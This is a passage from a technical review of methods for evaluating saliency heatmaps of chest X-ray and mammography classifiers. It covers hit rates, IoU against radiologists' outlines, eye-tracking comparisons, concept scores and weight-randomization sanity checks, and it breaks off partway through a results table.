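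Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, corrects for this in an audit of mammography classifiers by giving every image its own chance level. A map scores a hit there if its peak lies within 5 millimetres of the cancer, so the chance level is

π = |D₅| / |B|

where |D₅| is the area of the lesion plus its 5-millimetre margin and |B| is the area of the breast. The margin makes a large difference for small lesions. Around a circular lesion 10 millimetres across, it quadruples the target.

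Jaheen's other score, the energy lift, uses the whole map instead of its peak. It compares the average heatmap value inside the lesion M with the average value in the rest of the breast:

λ = log₂ { [E/|M|] / [(1 − E)/(|B| − |M|)] }

Here E is the share of the map's total that falls inside the lesion. A uniform map scores 0 bits whatever the lesion's size, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. Suppose the heart covers 25% of a chest film and receives 40% of the colour, while a nodule covers 1% and receives 10%. The heart has the larger raw share, but its energy lift is only 1 bit, compared with about 3.5 bits for the nodule. Jaheen adds a trace of uniform colour to each map so that the score stays finite when the lesion receives none. The highest possible score still rises as lesions get smaller, so comparing large and small lesions requires a further adjustment for size.

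In the audit, Grad-CAM peaks hit 58% of cancers in breasts with little dense tissue and 44% in dense breasts, where white glandular tissue can hide a tumour. Random peaks would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so differences in the chance hit rate do not explain the gap. About half of the gap disappeared when Jaheen adjusted for the kinds of lesions and images in each group. Dense breasts contained more cancers that appear as clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the maps located poorly.

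A random point is a weak baseline on a chest film, however, because anatomy makes the position of many findings predictable. Arun and colleagues used a stronger one, the average of radiologists' masks. Qiu shifted a heatmap's box, placed it at random or centred it on the film, and used whichever version scored best as the baseline. When a box counted as correct if at least a tenth of it lay inside the radiologist's box, a moved box was correct for every case of cardiomegaly in ChestX-ray14. Under the same rule, Grad-CAM reliably beat its moved boxes on three of the other seven findings, and class activation maps beat theirs on two. When the rule required an IoU of at least 0.1 instead, the counts were four and two.

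### Seven methods against radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heatmaps with radiologists as well as with a reference. They trained classifiers on CheXpert and tested the maps on its 668 test films from 500 patients. They studied ten findings: airspace opacity, atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema, enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central shadow between the lungs), lung lesion, pleural effusion, pneumothorax and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. They left out pneumonia because doctors don't diagnose it from the film alone. They released outlines as CheXlocalize, which several later studies reuse.

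Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, drew the reference outlines. Three others, with 9 to 18 years, outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The human benchmark is how well their outlines and points match the reference. Both groups knew from the labels which findings were present, so they only had to locate them.

The seven methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM are related to Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients differently in each cell, and Eigen-CAM shows the dominant pattern in the feature maps without using the score of any finding. Saporta and colleagues ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three convolutional networks (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4) and the other four methods on DenseNet-121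 only. To make the IoU comparison fair, they blurred the speckled maps before applying Otsu's method.

All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, and the detailed comparison uses that pair:

| Grad-CAM compared with the human benchmark | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall (95% interval) | 24.0% (18.2–29.6) | 29.4% (23.1–35.5) |
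| Shortfall for lung lesions (95% interval) | 76.2% (59.1–87.5) | 65.9% (35.3–91.7) |
| Findings significantly below the benchmark | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Findings significantly above the benchmark | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The shortfalls are relative, so 24.0% means that Grad-CAM's average IoU was 0.76 times the radiologists'. They also understate the shortfall for a typical classifier, because Saporta and colleagues averaged the maps of many training checkpoints. Maps from the best single checkpoint had a lower IoU for all ten findings and a lower hit rate for six.

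Lung lesions had the largest shortfall on both measures. Their intervals are wide because lung lesions are rare in these data. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, only 10 of the 720 frontal CheXpert films had a lung lesion.

Support devices are the clearest example of how a classifier can be accurate while its heatmap is poorly placed. The classifier recognized them with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's average IoU was 0.163 and its peak fell on a device in only 35.5% of cases. The radiologists' hit rate was above 90%. Tubes and wires are thin, so a coarse heatmap can easily peak beside one. Since Grad-CAM's peak usually misses devices even for a network trained to find them, a pneumothorax classifier may be relying on a chest drain even when its heatmap peaks next to the drain.

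Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on atelectasis and on consolidation, where it was 128.1% higher. Both findings often fade gradually into normal lung, so radiologists can reasonably disagree about where they end. Differences in how the benchmark and reference outlines were drawn may also have helped Grad-CAM. Qiu measured 1,294 pairs of outlines and found that the benchmark outline typically had only 68% of the area of the reference outline. An outline of that size cannot score above 0.68 even if it lies entirely inside the reference, whereas a large Grad-CAM heatmap region may fill a large reference outline better. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding, which suggests that its advantage came from covering more area rather than from locating the disease more accurately.

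### Size, shape and confidence

Saporta and colleagues used regression to relate Grad-CAM's scores to the size and shape of each finding. In the regression, IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest example of a finding to the largest. It fell by 0.43 from the least elongated example to the most elongated, and by 0.26 from the least irregular to the most irregular. Elongation is the ratio of the long side to the short side of the tightest rectangle around the finding, and irregularity is the share of that rectangle that the finding leaves empty. Grad-CAM therefore does worst on small, elongated or irregular findings, and hit rate followed the same pattern.

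Chance explains part of the size effect, since a large finding is easier to hit. But the radiologists were tested on the same findings, and their lead over Grad-CAM also grew as findings became smaller and more complex in shape. Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid contributes to this. A radiologist who inspected the maps with them also noticed that Grad-CAM often merged separate patches of disease into one large area. The number of patches had no significant effect on Grad-CAM's scores, but it did affect the gap between its hit rate and the radiologists'.

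Heatmaps also tended to match the outlines better when the classifier was more confident. Across all ten findings, the rank correlation between predicted probability and IoU was 0.285, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.690 for pleural effusion and 0.734 for pneumothorax, though the latter is based on only 11 cases. Saporta and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when a model makes a confident positive prediction.

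The evidence for that advice is weaker than the correlations imply. The analysis included the classifier's errors, and it blanked the highlighted region whenever the probability fell below a threshold chosen for each finding. A blank region has an IoU of 0, so for findings with a threshold above zero, the procedure itself tied low confidence to a low score. In a separate analysis of true positives, higher confidence was associated with better localization for only four of the ten findings.

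### How far the comparison can be trusted

Saporta and colleagues limited their main results to X-rays with both a highlighted region and a reference outline, so that the classifier's mistakes would not count against the heatmap method. This suits a comparison of methods but excludes false alarms, which have no reference outline and are the cases where a reader would most need the heatmap to look wrong. When they included the classifier's errors, the number of findings on which Grad-CAM had a significantly lower IoU than the radiologists rose from five to seven.

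Scoring heatmaps only on the findings a network detected can raise or lower its hit rate. On CheXpert, Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 had a hit rate of 0.541 over all outlined findings and 0.687 over those it had flagged. For their vision transformer, the hit rate fell from 0.368 to 0.151 when restricted in the same way.

The reference outlines are a matter of judgment. The radiologists' average IoU was highest for cardiomegaly, at 0.720. Their points usually agreed with the reference better than their outlines did, and their hit rate exceeded 90% for cardiomegaly, enlarged cardiomediastinum, pneumothorax and support devices. In one example of an enlarged cardiomediastinum, however, a radiologist's outline overlapped the reference well but the chosen point fell outside it. Saporta and colleagues recommend reporting both IoU and hit rate, because differences in drawing that have little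 to do with diagnosis lower IoU.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that drafts radiology reports, calls overlap measures "the wrong yardstick" for attention maps because a model can use the correct region without its map tracing the exact border of the lesion. This is a fair objection to IoU, but it does not explain why Grad-CAM did worse than radiologists, since hit rate ignores borders and Grad-CAM's average shortfall was larger on hit rate than on IoU.

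A more basic difficulty is that a poor score does not show whether the classifier or the heatmap is wrong. Saporta and colleagues describe three possible causes: the classifier uses the wrong part of the film and the heatmap shows this correctly, the classifier uses the right part and the heatmap misplaces it, or both are wrong. Any of these could apply to support devices. The network may detect them partly from other signs that a patient is very ill, or it may use the tubes themselves while Grad-CAM puts its peak a centimetre away. Saporta and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these maps to judge whether a model uses the right part of the film.

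### Newer models

Grad-CAM's shortfall has persisted in later tests on CheXlocalize, where Chapagai and colleagues measured a hit rate of 0.575 against 0.888 for radiologists. Grad-CAM looks worse still against Qiu's moved boxes. With a required IoU of 0.1, it beat its own moved boxes on three of ten findings, and class activation maps beat theirs on three of eight. The totals differ because Qiu drops any finding that a moved box always gets right. The benchmark radiologists beat their moved boxes on seven of eight findings, so the test can be passed. Their lead depends partly on the outlines, since the count fell to four of eight when Qiu swapped the two groups of radiologists and the smaller outlines became the target.

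Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, asked vision-language models to locate findings directly. They laid an 8 by 8 grid over each CheXlocalize test film, told the model which finding was present and asked for the cell that showed it best. An answer counted as a hit if at least half of the cell lay inside the reference outline. The averages cover nine findings, without support devices:

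| | Hit rate | Hit rate with three example films |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% | – |
| Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 | 59.9% | – |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% | 40.8% |
| MedGemma, a medical model | 17.7% | 32.0% |
| Random cell | 11.9% | – |

The radiologist and Grad-CAM figures come from Saporta and colleagues, who scored points rather than cells, so small differences mean little. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has released stronger models since. The task also differs from explanation, because the models were answering a question about location rather than explaining a diagnosis they had made.

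GPT-4's results show why a random cell is too easy a baseline. GPT-4 scored 89.1% on cardiomegaly, well above GPT-5's 72.0%, by consistently choosing cells in the middle of the film, where the heart is. It also kept choosing the middle for edema, which is in the lungs, and scored much lower than GPT-5 on that finding. GPT-5 varied its answers more, and a radiologist judged only 6.3% of them to be in anatomically implausible places for the finding, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4 and 29.9% for MedGemma.

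*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared the internal attention maps of several medical vision-language models with radiologists' boxes and outlines. The maps never overlapped the true region more than they overlapped shifted or random regions, and no method put more than 22% of its map inside the outline on CheXlocalize.

Developers can improve localization by building it into the network. *CLARiTy* (2025) describes a vision transformer that learns a separate mask for each finding, with the final step of converting maps to boxes fitted on validation images. On ChestX-ray14, with images 224 pixels wide, 15.4% of the model's nodule boxes reached an IoU of 0.5. With images 512 pixels wide, 23.1% did. None of the comparison methods exceeded 1.3%. Most of the model's boxes still fell short, but the improvement shows that the near-zero scores of earlier methods were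 not due to the films themselves.

A map can match radiologists' boxes more closely and still be a less faithful explanation of the classifier. Qiu built a map that uses no classifier. It uses a network trained without disease labels to compare each patch of a film with the same position in 1,000 other films, and marks the patches that look unusual. Averaged over eight findings in ChestX-ray14, 50% of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.1 with the radiologist's, compared with 48% for class activation maps and 53% for Grad-CAM. Multiplying the unusualness map by the class activation map raised the figure to 60%, although the gain disappeared when Qiu used other rules to draw the boxes. The combined map was also less faithful than the class activation map. Its correlation with an occlusion map of the same classifier was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for class activation maps.

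## Other ways to measure clinical relevance

An outline marks where a finding is, but a radiologist's evidence for it can be elsewhere on the X-ray. Researchers have therefore also compared heatmaps with radiologists' opinions and eye movements and with chest anatomy, and tested whether a network uses particular radiological signs.

### What an outline leaves out

When part of a lung collapses, it often pulls the windpipe, heart or diaphragm towards it. A displaced windpipe is good evidence of collapse, but a heatmap that marked only the windpipe would have an IoU of 0 with an outline of the collapsed lung. Some landmarks matter without being signs of disease. In *Creation and Validation of a Chest X-Ray Dataset*, Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) note that the collarbones show whether the patient was rotated, and rotation changes how abnormalities look.

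Some evidence has no single location. One lung may look abnormal only because it is paler than the other, and an outline covers only one of the two regions being compared. In a small effusion, the sign is the loss of the sharp angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs, because fluid has filled it. A heatmap can highlight that corner, but it does not show whether the classifier responded to the missing angle or to a white patch. Lago and colleagues suggest scoring heatmaps against several layers of reference, starting with the lesion and adding the surrounding structures that people use as context.

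Averages over findings also ignore how harmful each error is. Suppose, hypothetically, that one method's peak hits 90% of enlarged hearts and 50% of pneumothoraces, while another's hits 70% of each, so both average 70%. A missed pneumothorax can quickly become dangerous. If pneumothorax counts four times as much as an enlarged heart, the first method's average falls to 58% and the second's stays at 70%. The right weights depend on where a hospital uses the classifier, and none of the measures below includes such weights.

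### Ratings by radiologists

A radiologist who rates a heatmap can take all of this context into account. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) showed three radiologists 160 films, 110 of them with a pneumothorax. The radiologists first judged each film with only a vision transformer's prediction beside it, then judged it again with a heatmap added and rated the map's usefulness from 1 to 5.

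Seventy films came with Grad-CAM maps and 70 with attention-based maps. The attention-based method is a form of rollout weighted by the gradient of the finding's score. The votes for "useful" were:

| Network's prediction | Attention-based map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax correctly detected | 47 of 90 (52%) | 46 of 90 (51%) |
| Pneumothorax correctly ruled out | 11 of 30 (37%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
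| Pneumothorax missed | 22 of 45 (49%) | 15 of 45 (33%) |
| False alarm | 19 of 45 (42%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| All films | 99 of 210 (47%) | 82 of 210 (39%) |

The attention-based maps received 17 more votes, 14 of them on films that the network got wrong. Votes on those films are hard to interpret because a map might be useful for different reasons. On a missed pneumothorax it might mark the lung edge, and on a false alarm it might mark a chest drain, which lets the reader reject the prediction. Participants said afterwards that they had learned from the maps that the network was using drains. Usefulness votes therefore count both plausible maps and maps that reveal a fault.

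The other 20 films had control maps that were not produced by a network. On the ten films where the network had correctly detected a pneumothorax, the control maps got 19 of 30 votes (63%), more than either real method. On the ten where it had missed one, they got 4 of 30. The results section describes all the controls as drawn from the reference outlines, but according to the methods section ten were random patterns, which would explain the low vote on the missed cases. If so, even a map made from the outline convinces radiologists only about two-thirds of the time, and the real maps come fairly close despite overlapping poorly with the outlines. Averaged over thresholds, only about 16% of the area that the attention-based maps highlighted on this dataset lay inside the outline, and 11% for Grad-CAM.

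The study is small, and its three raters were co-authors, one of them a first-year resident. Each film had only one map, so the two methods were rated on different patients. The ratings are also weak evidence about diagnosis, since the readers' sensitivity rose only from 64% to 65% when they saw the maps.

Other rating scales score location directly. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), one radiologist graded 116 attention maps from 1 (hotspot on unrelated anatomy or hardware) to 5 (hotspot centred on the disease). On this scale, a map that correctly shows a network's reliance on a chest drain gets the lowest grade. Ratings can also depend on the display as well as the explanation. After complaints about readability, the radiologist regraded 12 cases in a higher-contrast colour scheme.

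### Where radiologists look

Eye-tracking records what radiologists attend to without requiring them to draw or rate anything. A camera follows their eyes, and software turns each pause in their gaze, called a fixation, into a blurred spot on a heatmap. Longer pauses produce brighter spots.

Two public datasets supply eye-tracking recordings for films from MIMIC-CXR. For EGD-CXR, Karargyris and colleagues recorded one radiologist reading 1,083 films, split equally between normal chests, pneumonia and heart failure. The dataset also includes boxes around 17 anatomical structures. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes 3,032 recordings from five chest radiologists, covering 2,616 films. After dictating each report, the radiologists drew ellipses around the abnormalities.

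Radiologists' gaze only loosely matches the areas of disease marked by those ellipses. The correlation between a film's gaze map and its ellipses averaged 0.380, and replacing the gaze map with the average gaze over all films lowered it only to 0.326. Radiologists search the whole chest, so most of their gaze falls on places where they find nothing. Timing could help separate search from recognition, since radiologists were most likely to be looking at an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they named it.

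In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used 91 films that all five radiologists had read. They trained convolutional networks, some with attention gates (learned masks that multiply the feature maps), on 14 labels. Because a gaze map is not specific to one finding, they merged the Grad-CAM maps of all 14 labels before comparing them with the radiologists' gaze.

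Almost any map centred on the chest correlates with gaze, so they also calculated a corrected score:

corrected score = corr(map, gaze on this film) − corr(map, average gaze)

For example, a map that correlates at 0.40 with the gaze on its own film and at 0.45 with the average gaze scores −0.05.

| Map compared with radiologists' gaze | Plain correlation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 |
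| Outline of the lungs and the area between them | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, network without attention gates | 0.437 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, network with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 |

On plain correlation, a simple lung outline predicts a radiologist's gaze as well as another radiologist's gaze does. After correction, one version of Grad-CAM also does as well as another radiologist's gaze, and Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is. This holds on the corrected score, but both values are close to 0, the score of a random map. On a second corrected score, where 0.5 is chance, the radiologists did better than Grad-CAM (0.558 against 0.529).

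The map that best matched gaze also gave equal weight to all 14 labels, including findings the network predicted were absent. When the map included only findings the network had detected, the corrected score fell to −0.002. The best-matching map therefore covers every finding the network can predict and does not explain any particular prediction.

### The share of colour inside the chest

Another measure needs no radiologist once software has outlined the anatomy. For a region R, such as the lungs, it is the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside:

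S(R) = Σᵢ∈R |Mᵢ| / Σᵢ |Mᵢ|

As with hit rate, the chance level depends on the region's size. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), the lungs covered 24.1% of the image grid on CheXpert test films, so a uniform map would have about 24.1% of its colour there.

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports the opposite quantity for children's films, the share of attribution outside the body. This share averaged 17.0% on films that the network classified as normal, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Whether that is high depends on how much of each film lies outside the body. The software defined the body as the largest bright area after Otsu thresholding, so parts of the lungs, which are dark, could have counted as outside it.

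A map that correctly highlights an enlarged heart would score badly against a lung mask, so Chapagai and colleagues used a region covering both lungs and the heart with a small margin. It contained on average 99.0% of the pixels in radiologists' outlines on CheXpert, 98.0% of the area of their boxes on VinDr-CXR and 96.3% on the NIH films. Colour outside this region is therefore almost always in a place no radiologist would mark, but colour inside it is much weaker evidence that a map is correct, since the region also contains most chest drains, pacemaker leads and healthy tissue.

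Smaller regions would make the test stricter. For instance, a developer could use the boxes in EGD-CXR to measure how much of an effusion map falls in the angle between the diaphragm and ribs on the correct side. This would still measure only location, and several signs can appear in the same place.

### Scores for named signs

Concept-based methods try to measure which sign a network uses, rather than which part of the image it uses. A widely used score is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user collects films that show a sign, such as a visible lung edge, and films that do not. A linear classifier separates the two sets by their activations in one layer, which gives a direction v that represents the sign. For each film with the finding, the slope ∇z·v, with the gradient taken at that layer, is positive if more of the sign would raise the logit z. The TCAV score is the share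 of these films with a positive slope.

The invented pneumothorax classifier described earlier adds 3 to the logit for a drain and 0.5 for a visible lung edge. If the layer represents the two signs separately, both slopes are positive on every film, and both signs get a TCAV score of 100%. The scores show that the network uses the lung edge, but a user also needs the size of the slopes to see that the drain has six times the effect.

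The example films can also mislead. Oakden-Rayner found that most films in ChestX-ray14 that show a pneumothorax also show a drain. A set of films chosen for a visible lung edge could therefore include many with drains, and the direction labelled "lung edge" would then partly represent drains.

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of named concepts, such as radiographic signs, and then predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, describe a post-hoc version that builds this list from the features of an already trained network. On chest X-rays, a physician can directly test whether effusion matters to the prediction by changing its estimated value. But Nguyen and colleagues also cite evidence that bottleneck models can rely on shortcuts instead of the intended meaning of their concepts. The post-hoc version's explanation also applies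 to the new predictor built on the concepts, and to the original classifier only to the extent that the two work the same way.

### How the reference standard changes the verdict

Every comparison with radiologists also depends on what the radiologists were shown. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) tested this for classifiers in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, using 650 films and their reports from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the films without seeing the reports, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The same two also labelled the reports without seeing the films.

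Across 12 findings, the film labels contained 794 positives, and the report labels were negative for 469 of them (59%). In the other direction, the report labels contained 618 positives, of which 245 (40%) were negative on the film. Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used a weighted version, in which confusing positive with negative counts more than confusing either with uncertain.

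The two radiologists agreed well about what the reports said, with kappas of 0.80 to 0.94 on the four most common findings. They agreed much less about the films, with kappas of 0.67 for effusion and 0.15 for atelectasis. Agreement on consolidation was the highest between readers of the reports (0.94) but the lowest between report and film (about 0.22). The adjudicating radiologist attributed many of the disagreements to missing clinical history. A pale area could be infection, fluid or blood, and a radiologist who knows the patient's history may call it consolidation, while one who sees only the film calls it an opacity.

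These differences changed which models looked best. Average AUROC for consolidation was 0.77 against film labels and 0.71 against report labels. The top model for consolidation on film labels came 13th on report labels, and the top model for atelectasis on report labels came ninth on film labels. Among fine-tuned vision-language models, the rank correlation between film-label and report-label results for atelectasis was only about 0.21. For effusion, which is easier to recognize without a history, the correlation across all models was about 0.96.

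Labels can differ even between two parts of the same report. On 735 films from MIMIC-CXR, labels from the section describing the film and those from the section summarizing its meaning had an average kappa of 0.31. Film labels are suited for testing what a network can detect in the image and report labels for testing whether its output matches the clinical interpretation, so Fytas and colleagues recommend neither as the universal reference.

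They did not test heatmaps, but the problem applies there too. Someone who draws an outline without the patient's history marks what is visible, while a doctor who knows the history may give a higher rating to a heatmap that highlights a different area. Heatmap rankings could shift as Qiu's result on CheXlocalize did when the two groups of radiologists were swapped.

### Criteria proposed for clinical use

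Several groups have tried to specify what a clinical explanation should achieve. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, propose five criteria. The first two guide the choice between forms of explanation, such as a heatmap or a similar past case, and the other three guide the choice of method:

| Criterion | Requirement | How to measure it |
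|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Clinicians understand the explanation without technical training | Interviews or questionnaires |
| Clinical relevance | The explanation fits how clinicians reason about the task | Interviews or questionnaires |
| Truthfulness | The explanation reflects what the model used | Changes to the image or the model |
| Informative plausibility | The explanation looks more plausible when the prediction is right | Plausibility scores for correct and wrong predictions |
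| Computational efficiency | The explanation arrives fast enough for clinical work | Computing time |

Most studies report how plausible explanations look, whereas informative plausibility measures whether they look less plausible when the prediction is wrong. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) explains that clinicians use plausibility to find errors, so a method that always looks plausible doesn't help them. In Wollek and colleagues' study, attention-based maps had the better overall rating, but their share of useful votes was 52% on correctly detected pneumothoraces and 46% on wrong predictions, compared with 51% and 30% for Grad-CAM. If the votes measured plausibility, Grad-CAM would be the more informative method because its share fell further on wrong predictions. If readers voted for maps that exposed an error, the conclusion would reverse, so studies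 should have readers rate plausibility and usefulness separately.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on medical scans that combine several types of image, and all 16 methods failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility. The study did not use chest X-rays, so its result is a reason for caution about these methods but does not show how well they perform on chest X-rays.

Other proposals differ mainly in the order of testing. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, a news report on a 2026 framework in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, describes technical robustness as the foundation for fit to the clinical task. Lago and colleagues instead put plausibility before faithfulness and set no pass mark for any criterion. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) covers the reporting of studies of explanations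 in clinical decision support. A checklist makes studies easier to compare, but a developer still has to decide how much truthfulness is enough.

### Why a plausible map can still be unfaithful

Ratings, gaze scores and anatomical shares depend only on the heatmap, the X-ray and the human reference, so two networks that work in completely different ways get the same score if they produce the same maps. Even a map made without a network can score well, as Wollek and colleagues' control maps and the lung outline in the gaze study did.

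The unfaithful map in the drain example would probably score well on all three measures because it marks the lung edge, which lies inside the chest and is somewhere radiologists look themselves. TCAV does use the network's gradients, but it would also give the classifier in that example the maximum score for using the lung edge.

Training can also make a model's maps agree with radiologists' gaze. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) describes a model that learns from radiologists' gaze and predicts gaze maps similar to theirs. This similarity shows that the model learned to imitate gaze, but its diagnosis could still rest on other features.

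An explanation can also match a model's answers closely but overlap poorly with radiologists' outlines. *AtomEx* (2026) converts a vision transformer's predictions into scorecards with whole-number points. On 413 CheXlocalize films, the scorecards reproduced the network's answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.943 for effusion and 0.949 for edema. Yet the regions they marked had the lowest AUROC against radiologists' outlines of all the methods that worked, partly because each region is either on or off while the other maps have many shades. Matching the network's answers does not prove that a scorecard uses the same evidence, but a developer who selected explanations by overlap alone would have discarded the scorecards.

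Researchers still treat plausible heatmaps as evidence of what a network relies on. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven heatmap methods to X-rays with confirmed findings and concluded that the predictions rest on relevant anatomy "instead of dataset-specific confounders". For pneumothorax, however, the heatmaps highlighted the edge of the chest cavity, where chest drains also often run.

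## Whether heatmaps depend on what the model learned

If a heatmap reflects what a classifier has learned, erasing what it learned should change the heatmap. Researchers test this by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and generating a new heatmap for the same X-ray. The test doesn't require a radiologist. A heatmap that only traces the anatomy should fail it, however plausible it looks.

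### Overwriting the weights layer by layer

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the last layer's trained weights with random ones and recomputed the heatmap, then did the same for each earlier layer in turn until no trained weights remained. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on everyday photographs, this took 17 steps. Randomizing one layer at a time and leaving the others intact gave similar results.

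They also ran a version of the test that shuffles the training labels instead of scrambling the weights. A network trained on shuffled labels can memorize them (theirs exceeded 95% accuracy on the training images) but learns nothing that helps it classify new images. If a method draws the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot explain how images relate to diagnoses.

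Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and an edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar images. These results agree with the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image.

Whether integrated gradients passes the randomization test depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the map's values. After several steps of randomization, a bird in one photograph was still recognizable on the map, and the absolute values still correlated with the original ones. But the signs became random almost as soon as the top layers did. The bird remained recognizable because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value, so the map resembles the photograph even when the gradients are noise.

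The test can rule a method out, but it cannot show that a method is faithful. If someone mirrored every Grad-CAM map from left to right, the maps would mark the wrong lung but pass just as easily, because they would depend on the weights exactly as much as the originals.

### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Most of these studies compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM). For a patch at the same position in maps A and B,

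SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the denominators away from zero. The left factor compares brightness and the right factor compares pattern. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps score close to 0. If two patches have equal means, variances of 0.04 each and a covariance of 0.03, the SSIM is about 1 × 0.06/0.08 = 0.75.

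Whether a method passes can depend on the measure used. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps of photographs stayed about as similar to the original maps as guided backpropagation's did, yet Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing because they saw its maps change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also depend on how the random weights are drawn. In that paper, rank correlations for integrated gradients fell to about zero once the last layer was random.

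### Eight methods on pneumothorax and pneumonia

Arun and colleagues applied the weight test to chest X-rays as one of four criteria:

- localization, or how well a map picks out the pixels inside radiologists' outlines or boxes
- sensitivity to the trained weights
- repeatability, or how similar the maps are when two networks of the same design are trained separately
- reproducibility, or how similar the maps are when the two networks have different designs

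The study used 10,675 films from a pneumothorax dataset with outlines and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset with bounding boxes. Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 were trained on each dataset and reached AUROCs between 0.889 and 0.936. The eight methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI.

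They measured localization by treating each map as a pixel classifier and computing the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. Lowering the threshold for counting a pixel as highlighted raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the AUPRC summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. A perfect map scores 1, while a random map scores roughly the share of the film that the outline covers, or about 0.02 for a pneumothorax that fills 2% of the film.

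AUPRC is stricter than AUROC for small targets. Suppose an X-ray has 1,000 pixels, 10 of them inside the outline of the disease, and a map highlights 8 of those 10 and 99 others. The map covers 80% of the disease and wrongly marks only 10% of the rest, which looks good on an AUROC, but its precision is 7%. In the pneumothorax data, the smoothed version of integrated gradients had an AUROC of 0.640 and an AUPRC of 0.024.

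| Localization (AUPRC) | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to localize (U-Net or RetinaNet) | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best heatmap method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of all training and validation masks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The average mask is the same for every X-ray, so it shows only where the disease usually is. On pneumonia, it outscored every method except XRAI. On pneumothorax, it did significantly better than the four methods based on plain or integrated gradients, and about as well as Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located pneumonia better when the network's weights were random than when they were trained.

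U-Net, which outlines regions pixel by pixel, and RetinaNet, which draws boxes, were trained on radiologists' outlines and boxes. The classifiers were trained only on labels for whole films, so it is unsurprising that their heatmaps scored lower. The pneumonia scores are higher throughout partly because pneumonia was marked with boxes, which cover more of the film than tight outlines and have simpler shapes.

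### The best localizer fails the randomization test

Arun and colleagues set a separate threshold for how much each method's maps must change. The threshold is the average SSIM between maps in 50 random pairs from the trained network. A method passes if randomizing all the weights changes its maps at least as much as switching to a different patient's film would.

| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM after randomization (pass mark) | Pneumonia: SSIM after randomization (pass mark) |
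|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 (0.239), fail | 0.173 (0.200), pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314), fail | 0.253 (0.315), pass |
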